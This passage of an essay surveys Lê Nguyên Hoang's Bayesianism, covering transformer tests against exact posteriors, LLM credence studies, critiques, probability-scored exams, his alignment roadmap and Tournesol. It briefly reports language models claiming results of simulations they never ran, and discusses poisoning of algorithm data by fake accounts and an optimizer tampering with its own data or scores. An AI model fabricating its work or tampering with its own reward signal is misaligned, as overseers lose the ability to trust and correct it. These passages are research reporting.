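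The researcher still has some freedom in choosing the algorithm, its starting point and the penalty for each step. Early stopping also may not easily explain some biases. For example, if evidence against a belief makes some people hold it more strongly, they have moved in the wrong direction, whereas a walk that stops early usually moves too little.

### When a learning algorithm is exactly Bayesian

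Some learning algorithms apply Bayes' rule exactly. Chapter 11 of *The Equation of Knowledge* connects the rule with multiplicative weights, a method for combining the forecasts of several "experts", which may be people or programs. The algorithm gives each expert a weight and reduces it according to the expert's loss, a measure of how bad the latest forecast was. In the exponential version, the update is

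new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−η × loss)

The learning rate η determines how strongly the algorithm reacts, and the sign ∝ means that we rescale the weights afterwards so that they add up to 1. Now let the loss be −ln p, where p is the probability that the expert gave to what happened. Since exp(η ln p) = p^η, the update becomes

new weight ∝ old weight × p^η

With η = 1, this is Bayes' rule. The weights are credences, and p is P(D|T).

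Suppose two experts start with equal weights. The first gives rain a probability of 80%, the second gives it 20%, and it rains. With η = 1, the first expert's weight rises to 4/5. With η = 1/2, it rises only to 2/3, as if the evidence were weaker, and with η = 2, it rises to 16/17.

Hoang argues that this connection explains the success of multiplicative weights and of variants such as AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. But whether the weights equal the posterior probabilities of the experts' theories depends on the loss function. With squared error they generally do not, though the algorithm can still perform well.

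### Testing transformers against exact posteriors

A neural network contains no explicit list of theories, so researchers have to test whether it behaves like a Bayesian. Suppose they draw a source at random from a known prior, generate a sequence from it, train a network to predict each next symbol, and repeat this with a new source every time. Bayesian forecasts have the lowest expected log loss, so training pushes the network towards them, though it may not get there.

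In 2021, Samuel Müller and colleagues used this method to train transformers, the networks behind current language models, to approximate Bayesian posterior predictions. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to approximate Solomonoff induction by training networks on the output of programs with limited length and running time.

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) designed tasks for which they could calculate the exact posterior. In one task, a secret code pairs 20 inputs one-to-one with 20 outputs, and the network sees the pairs one at a time. After five pairs, Bayes' rule gives each of the 15 unused outputs a probability of 1/15. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible codes and the training set contained only 100,000, so memorizing codes would not help. The transformer's uncertainty was within about a thousandth of a bit of the exact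 value, while simple feed-forward networks of similar size did far worse.

A network could pass this test without representing a posterior over codes. It would only need to spread the probability evenly over the outputs that have not yet appeared. Agarwal and colleagues therefore describe their result as one about the function the transformer computes from inputs to outputs.

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) also tested what happens when a transformer's assumptions are wrong. They trained it on sequences of 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of numbers that followed separate random processes. They then shuffled the meanings of the symbols without retraining the network. A Bayesian who relies on the old meanings keeps making worse forecasts than necessary, however long the sequence gets. In one setting, they calculated in advance that this extra loss would approach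 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, it was 2.299 bits for the exact Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for the transformer. This similarity in their errors is stronger evidence that the transformer approximates Bayes' rule than agreement on correct answers would be, because good predictors of any kind tend to agree when they are right.

Small networks did not always find the structure. In another task, with 16 symbols, the pairing changed with every sequence, so the network had to infer it each time. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers had extra losses of 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, slightly worse than the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that does not use the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040 bits, close to the 0.038 bits of the Bayesian predictor that uses them.

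Feder and Urbanke warn that equal losses do not prove that a network computes a posterior. Their sources were artificial, and their largest network had 26 million parameters. *Universal priors* (2026) reports that a transformer departs systematically from Bayes' rule when test sequences differ in length from the training sequences. Its answers then match an "α-posterior", which raises the likelihood P(D|T) to a power α. This is the exponential-weights update with a learning rate other than 1.

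None of these results shows that a network has Solomonoff's prior. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that a network can predict and compress text well without weighting programs by their length.

### Language models that state their credences

Ordinary language models are harder to test because nobody knows what prior their training data imply. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models revise their credences more consistently with Bayes' rule.

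Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, avoided the problem by supplying the prior. They invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments, gave language models all the relevant probabilities, and asked for a posterior after each result. When models had to answer immediately, their final credence in the true protein averaged more than 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. When newer models could reason at length before answering, their posteriors were nearly exact.

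In a harder version, no formula gave the probabilities, so the models had to simulate the experiments. Without a tool for this, they reported results of simulations they had never run. With access to Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working Monte Carlo program and performed as well as the Bayesian benchmark. Here the mechanism is visible because the program approximates Bayes' rule by sampling, whatever happens inside the network.

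The models' credences were less consistent across conversations than within one. When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate chats, the answers usually allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates in games were roughly Bayesian at first but became less so as play continued. The models Filbry and colleagues tested were not among the strongest available by late 2026, so the results may understate what current models can do.

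### Ngo's objection: the ideal is a different kind of thing

Even if brains and machines behave roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, the ideal may teach us little about them. In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo compares the ideal to Blockhead, an imaginary machine with a giant lookup table that lists the best action for every series of observations that could occur in a million years. Blockhead would act perfectly, but studying it would teach nobody how to reason, because it only looks things up. Ngo argues that Solomonoff induction isn't reasoning either, because it simulates every possible universe instead.

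Ngo adds that copying the ideal can be bad advice. Making a prediction before the data arrive stops people from adjusting their story to fit the result, but it doesn't help an ideal Bayesian, which can judge each theory equally well afterwards. People have to decide which features of the ideal to copy, and Ngo thinks the useful ones, such as starting from base rates, can be justified without it.

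Hoang's position partly agrees with this, since pragmatic Bayesianism accounts for the time and memory that computation requires, which the ideal ignores. But Hoang still aims to approximate the ideal, and Ngo rejects that aim.

In another reply, a reader of the essay compared Solomonoff induction to the Carnot engine, a theoretical heat engine of maximum efficiency that a good engine designer should know about even though no car contains one. Another reader had worked on a large company's spelling and grammar checker and realized that part of it was, in effect, multiplying a prior by evidence. Two exponents in the formula differed, and Bayes' rule suggested no reason why they should. The reader traced the difference to test data that had leaked into the training data, and correcting the error improved the checker.

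Ngo asked defenders of Bayesianism to state it in a form that evidence could refute. The experiment with shuffled symbols comes closest to meeting that request. Feder and Urbanke used Bayes' rule to calculate how large a transformer's error should be, and the measurement could have proved them wrong. However, their Bayesian predictor was one that a computer can evaluate, for a small, known family of sources. Their success therefore supports Bayes' rule as a tool more than it supports Solomonoff induction.

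### Sterkenburg's objection: the ideal gives little guidance

Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff induction neither justifies Ockham's razor nor gives machine learning a useful goal. Sterkenburg notes that the convergence proof never uses the larger weights of simple theories, and also questions whether simplicity is essential to the method. The computer's random input normally comes from a fair coin, but a suitable biased coin yields the same set of Solomonoff predictors, although a program's probability then depends on which bits it contains as well as on its length.

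Hoang replies that a version of Ockham's razor is a theorem of Bayesianism with a one-line proof. One theorem of this kind follows from credences adding up to at most 1. For example, no more than 100 theories can have a credence of 1% or higher, and no more than 1,000 can have 0.1% or higher. Since there are finitely many programs of each length, credences must eventually approach zero as programs get longer. But this is true of every prior, including one that gives higher credence to 1,000-bit programs than to 10-bit ones. So a reasoner can't use the theorem to decide how much to prefer simplicity among the theories that matter in practice.

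Some researchers describe Solomonoff induction as a gold standard that machine learning approaches as computers improve. Sterkenburg replies that any program that makes predictions counts as an approximation of it, given a suitable programming language and limits on length and time. Being an approximation therefore doesn't distinguish good methods from bad ones. Solomonoff induction is also guaranteed to converge on all computable sequences, but the diagonal argument shows that no computable approximation has this guarantee. This leaves only the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible.

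Sterkenburg discusses work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who found that neural networks with random parameters favor functions that a common compression algorithm can describe briefly. He considers this a possibly important fact about one bias, and thinks researchers should ask which data that bias suits. Hoang can accept that advice, since *The Equation of Knowledge* presents priors as unavoidable.

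*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) gives the strongest defense of the gold standard by calculating how much of the ideal's accuracy an approximation keeps. If a network's expected log loss over a whole sequence is at most η bits higher than the ideal mixture's, then its total squared error, averaged over sources according to their prior weights, exceeds the mixture's by at most η ln 2. A program can meet this condition for sequences of a fixed length, so the diagonal argument does not rule out such an approximation.

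This guarantee allows very poor forecasts for rare sources. Suppose the ideal mixture gives an opening string a probability of one in a million. A network copies the mixture everywhere else, but after this string it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next 10,000 steps. This change adds at most 0.01 bits to its expected loss. But if a source always begins with that string and continues in a fixed pattern, the network's next 10,000 forecasts are no better than guesses. A network could fail in this way and still get a good average score on a benchmark. Li and Teng show that giving a rare family of sources a larger share of the training data improves the guarantee for that family.

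The choice of programming language also remains a problem. If program lengths in two languages differ by up to c bits, training a network on one language's prior and testing it on the other's may multiply η in the bound by as much as 4^c. For c = 50, that is about 10^30, which makes the guarantee useless unless η is extremely small.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) offers a different defense by replacing the ideal with one that accounts for running time. It explains how to predict sequences efficiently if a program can estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a given time. This is a strong assumption because such an estimator could tell truly random strings from the pseudorandom ones that short, fast programs generate, and much of modern cryptography relies on this being infeasible.

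## From teaching probability to making AI safe

The experiments above measured how closely people and machines follow Bayes' rule. Hoang has also tried to help both follow it more closely, through teaching and through research on AI safety.

### Exams that ask for credences

Hoang made a series of videos on Bayesianism for Science4All, which he recommends to French speakers alongside *The Equation of Knowledge*. But explaining Bayes' rule to people gives them little reason to use it. Olivier Bailleux, a computer science professor who had read the book, suggested to Hoang that exams could give students a reason. Hoang published the idea in 2019 as "Bayesian examination".

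In a Bayesian examination, students assign a probability to each answer of a multiple-choice question instead of picking one. The teacher can then tell a student who knew the answer from one who had a hunch, and students have less reason to commit to a single answer and defend it.

Hoang's example asks which Swiss city is home to the International Olympic Committee. If a student gives answer i the probability qᵢ, the score is

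score = 1 − Σ (qᵢ − tᵢ)²

where tᵢ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The right answer is Lausanne.

| Student | Geneva | Lausanne | Zurich | Lugano | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1% | 0.333 |
| Bob | 5% | 40% | 50% | 5% | 0.385 |
| No idea | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Certain and right | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Certain and wrong | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | −1 |

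Bob scores better than Alice even though he thought Zurich more likely. A student who picks a city at random and claims to be certain scores 1 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, an average of −0.5, while a student who admits ignorance scores 0.25.

Awarding the probability that the student gave to the right answer, 0.4 in Bob's case, would be simpler but would reward exaggeration. If Bob's answers are his true credences, he would score 0.415 on average by reporting them honestly, but 0.5 by claiming certainty about Zurich. Under Hoang's rule, he would still average 0.415 by reporting them honestly, but would average 0 by claiming certainty.

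This holds for any credences. If a student believes pᵢ and answers qᵢ, the expected score by the student's own lights is

Σ pᵢ² − Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²

The first sum depends only on what the student believes. The second is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only if every answer matches the student's credence. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Hoang prefers the term "incentive-compatible", which comes from the study of rules that reward honesty, a topic of his doctoral research.

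The first sum also rewards knowledge, since it rises from 0.25 for complete ignorance to 1 for certainty. Schemes that grade only confidence can fail to do this. *Methods of self-assessment of confidence for secondary school maths students* (2023) gives the example of a student who answers wrongly, reports that the answer is definitely wrong, and receives full marks.

### Objections to the scoring rule

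Some readers of Hoang's proposal disliked that the quadratic rule can give different scores to students who assigned the right answer the same probability. Suppose the first of four answers is right. A student who answered 50:25:25:0 scores 0.625, while one who answered 50:50:0:0 scores only 0.5. Even 40:20:20:20 scores 0.52, so a student can outscore 50:50:0:0 with less confidence in the right answer. Defenders replied that the first student at least knew that the second answer was doubtful. But the other student knew that the third was wrong, and it isn't obvious why this should count for less.

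The critics preferred to score the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which is also a proper rule and ignores how students divide the remaining probability among the wrong answers. One of them pointed out that this is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities a student gave to the right answers across the exam. The ratio of two students' products measures how strongly the exam results support one being better informed than the other. Students scored this way resemble the bettors to which Hoang compares theories.

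Under the logarithmic rule, a student who assigns 0% to the right answer scores minus infinity. The quadratic score never falls below −1, and Hoang chose it because students can easily check it. Under both rules, students get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, so the choice depends mostly on which rule they will understand and accept as fair. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) argues, partly from user testing, that most proper rules lack other qualities that matter in training, such as being intuitive, and that trainers may sometimes do better with a rule that is not quite proper.

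Honesty maximizes a student's score only on average. If Bob needs 0.9 on the Olympic question to pass, his honest answer can't earn more than 0.585, but claiming certainty about Zurich gives him an even chance of passing. A reader who had taken a graduate course with logarithmic scoring reported a milder case. He had been overconfident in the first exam because he cared more about having the top score than about his expected score. He also thought that students needed many low-stakes attempts before an important exam. The average probabilities showed the teacher which questions had confused the class, even when most students' top choice was right.

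The idea is older than Hoang's proposal. *QCM*, a French-language notice for a course exam, presents a scheme based on 1993 work by Leclercq and colleagues. Under this scheme, students earn the most points by telling the truth.

Hoang had not tried the method when he published it, and he asked teachers to try it. One reader built an app, *Bayes-Up*, which scores quizzes by the quadratic rule and lets teachers upload their own. Hoang's promotion of the app on YouTube helped it attract about 1,300 users, who answered some 30,000 questions in the first few months from late December 2019. For some quizzes, graphs of the answers showed that users were clearly overconfident, because they were right less often than their probabilities implied. The developer wrote that the data could also be used to find out whether users improve with practice.

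Researchers at the medical faculty in Lille wrote free software that reads credences from paper answer sheets and applies either scoring rule. Its results matched hand marking on all 30 test sheets. The software removes a practical obstacle to using such exams in large classes, but the test did not measure whether the exams make students reason better.

### Five parts of a safe algorithm

Hoang's work on AI safety also starts from incentives, this time those of algorithms. Hoang (2020), in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, proposes a research program for giving algorithms goals that people would want them to have, in a way that survives bugs, biased data and attacks. He posted a first version in 2018. The plan divides the problem into five jobs and gives each a person's name:

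- **Erin** collects data about the world.
- **Dave** infers from the data what state the world is probably in.
- **Charlie** scores how desirable each likely state is.
- **Bob** turns the scores into rewards.
- **Alice** chooses actions, such as which video to recommend, to earn as much reward as possible over time.

The names are a teaching device, and a single program could do several of the jobs.

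Hoang himself connects Dave's job to pragmatic Bayesianism by citing *The Equation of Knowledge*. The data may be incomplete or false, and people who want to influence a powerful algorithm have a reason to poison them. Hoang therefore proposes that the competing theories include the possibility that someone has tampered with the data. Since the full posterior is usually intractable, he suggests approximating it with variational methods or MCMC.

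A small example shows how much such a theory can matter. Suppose a video is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and honest viewers approve of reliable videos 80% of the time and unreliable ones 40% of the time. If all ten accounts that vote approve, the odds that the video is reliable are 1,024 to 1. Suppose there is also a 5% chance, whatever the video's quality, that one person controls all the accounts and makes every one approve. The odds then fall to about 3 to 1. With twenty approvals out of twenty, they are only 1.2 to 1, because unanimous approval is much more typical of fake accounts than of honest viewers.

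The protection depends on the modeler having thought of the attack and given it a sensible prior. An attacker who knows the model can also choose a pattern that looks honest under it, such as 17 approvals out of 20. Hoang therefore adds tools that don't rely on Bayes' rule, including cryptographic signatures and statistical methods that tolerate a limited share of malicious inputs. He has also raised the related question of how far honest Bayesians can agree if a few malicious ones infiltrate the group, though he had not found time to study it.

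Reliable credences also matter for Alice's job. An algorithm that makes billions of decisions a day and is right 99.9999% of the time still makes thousands of mistakes daily. Hoang wants such an algorithm to measure its own confidence and request help when its confidence is very low, which is close to what his exams reward in students.

### Preferences that are good enough

Hoang thinks it is probably hopeless to make Charlie's scores capture exactly what people want. He wants the scores to be good enough to avoid catastrophic outcomes, such as increased polarization, severe misinformation and major discrimination. This resembles the move from pure to pragmatic Bayesianism, although Hoang does not make the comparison in the roadmap.

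One method infers preferences from choices between pairs. It assumes that a person values option i at some number θᵢ and chooses i over j with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

A difference of 1.1 between the two values means that the person chooses i over j about 75% of the time. After a single choice of i, the difference that best fits the data is infinite, as if the person would always choose i. A prior prevents this. With a bell-curve prior on the difference, centered on 0 with a variance of 1, the most credible difference is about 0.4, which implies a 60% chance of choosing i again. Finding only this peak of the posterior takes much less computation than finding the whole posterior.

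People also disagree, so Charlie has to combine their preferences. Hoang considers using the median score, so that a few extreme scores have little effect. He acknowledges that a 5 from one person may not mean the same as a 5 from another. People also sometimes want things they would rather not want. Someone may choose a cat video but wish they preferred mathematics videos, and Hoang would like algorithms to serve the preference that person wishes they had. An algorithm that predicts what people would want if they were better informed has considerable room to overrule what they actually choose, and Hoang expects that people may find some results repellent.

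A good-enough score may also stop being good enough once an algorithm maximizes it. In 2020, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Rouault found that if the gap between a measure and the true goal has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough, maximizing the measure can make the two negatively correlated. An approximation that works on ordinary videos could therefore fail badly on the videos an optimizer selects. This is a serious difficulty for any plan that relies on approximate values, and it is one reason for Bob's job. Hoang wants the rewards to encourage Alice to improve the data, the world model and the scores instead of tampering with them, but he says it is unclear how to achieve this.

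### Predicting one's own decisions

Hoang separates inference from action more formally in his 2020 paper on Newcomb's paradox. In the standard puzzle, a player sees an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take both or only the closed one. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. Taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, yet players who take only the closed box tend to end up richer.

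Hoang divides the player into an epistemic system, which forms credences, and a decision system, which acts. The epistemic system has to be uncertain about what the decision system will do. If it gave a choice a probability of zero, it could not use Bayes' rule to infer what would follow from that choice.

In Hoang's version, the predictor forms a credence ω that the player will take one box, then puts the large prize R in the closed box with probability ω. The open box contains r. Let p be the epistemic system's own credence that the player will take one box, and let σ² be the variance of ω as the epistemic system sees it. This variance measures how much more the predictor seems to know. If the predictor is a Bayesian with the same prior and at least as much data, then

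P(prize | one box) = p + σ²/p

P(prize | both boxes) = p − σ²/(1 − p)

The difference between these is σ²/(p(1 − p)). Taking one box therefore has at least as high an expected reward when

r/R ≤ σ²/(p(1 − p))

With the usual sums, r/R is 0.001. Suppose p is 1/2, and the epistemic system expects the predictor's credence to be either 45% or 55%, with equal probability. Then σ² is 0.0025 and the right-hand side is 0.01, so even this slight advantage for the predictor makes taking one box better. Taking one box has an expected value of $505,000, against $496,000 for taking both. But if the predictor's credence were 49% or 51%, the right-hand side would be 0.0004 and taking both boxes would be better.

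The theorem doesn't settle the paradox for everyone. Hoang compares the expected rewards given each choice, but causal decision theorists care only about what the choice causes, and it can't change the contents of a box that the predictor has already filled. Hoang leaves out the extra tools that causal theories use because they go beyond the laws of probability. His result shows what those laws imply about the rewards, but the two camps disagree about whether that should determine the choice.

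Hoang also proves that no decision method always satisfies this standard. Suppose there are ten boxes, and the epistemic system is sure that a predictor knows its credences and has put the only prize in a box that the system gives the player at most a 10% chance of choosing. The system must then assign at least 90% probability to the player choosing badly. This resembles Putnam's diagonal argument, which also constructs a world that depends on the reasoner's own forecasts. The result doesn't apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's extension of Solomonoff induction to decisions, because rewards in its framework can't depend on the agent's credences about its own choices.

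According to the paper, even a reasoner who knows a decision algorithm and all its inputs may be unable to tell what the algorithm will decide without running it. Hoang, citing his book, concludes that computational limits create a further kind of uncertainty that the Bayesian framework alone does not cover. For example, the trillionth digit of π follows from mathematics, so the laws of probability give the correct digit a probability of 1 and the others 0. But a person who has not calculated it would sensibly give each possible digit 1/10. A reasoner with limited computation therefore needs rules for credences that the ideal doesn't supply.

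### Recommendation algorithms and Tournesol

Hoang sees social media as a practical version of Newcomb's problem. A recommendation algorithm has far more data than any user and may predict some of a user's clicks better than the user can. Hoang suggests that companies could use such predictions to trick people, even without an all-knowing predictor.

His moral theory gives a reason to worry about this. In Chapter 22 of the book, Hoang defends Bayesian consequentialism, which judges an action by the value of its consequences, each weighted by its credence. He argues that it is the only form of consequentialism consistent with the laws of probability, and he stresses catastrophes with non-negligible probability. Suppose a change to an algorithm brings a certain benefit of 10 and a one-in-1,000 chance of a loss of 100,000. The expected loss of 100 exceeds the benefit, so the change is a bad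 idea even though it would almost always turn out well.

On this view, it is hard to say how small a probability must be to count as negligible. Strict expected value calculations have no fixed cutoff, because a large enough disaster can matter however small its probability. A cutoff would keep far-fetched scenarios from dominating decisions, but it would need a separate justification.

In an online discussion, Hoang applied similar reasoning to YouTube. An algorithm trained to keep people watching may learn to recommend addictive videos, some of which anger or radicalize viewers. This could raise international tensions and therefore the risk of nuclear war. Hoang granted that the increase might not be the most dramatic, but thought it was already happening. The argument has the form of Bayesian consequentialism, although he didn't cite the chapter. He also gave no probability for any step,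 although the theory requires them and the conclusion depends on multiplying several uncertain ones.

Hoang's practical response is Tournesol, a platform that collects people's judgments of videos. He said its early algorithms were by no means final and hoped the database would encourage research on better ones. Contributors can rate their confidence in each judgment from zero to three stars, with two as the default. Hoang considered requiring anyone who claims three stars to leave a comment, so that others could dispute the judgment.

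The stars resemble the credences in Bayesian examination, but no scoring rule can reward honesty here, because nobody has an answer key for how good a video is. The platform fits the roadmap more closely. It gathers the kind of data that Charlie's job requires, and it has to deal with fake accounts, a problem that is part of Dave's job. The title of one paper on Tournesol describes "permissionless" governance with "security guarantees", which means that anyone can take part but attackers can do only limited damage.

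Hoang has continued to work on learning from human preferences. In 2025, he and six co-authors, including El-Mhamdi and Rouault, published a paper on monotonicity in AI alignment. Monotonicity here is roughly the requirement that telling a system that one answer is better than another should not make it rate the better answer lower. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), which studies how to score items from a mixture of comparisons and ratings, cites that paper and two on Tournesol. These topics continue the work that the roadmap assigned to Charlie, but they are less closely related to the book's Bayesianism than Dave's job is, since Hoang cites that Bayesianism directly for Dave's job.
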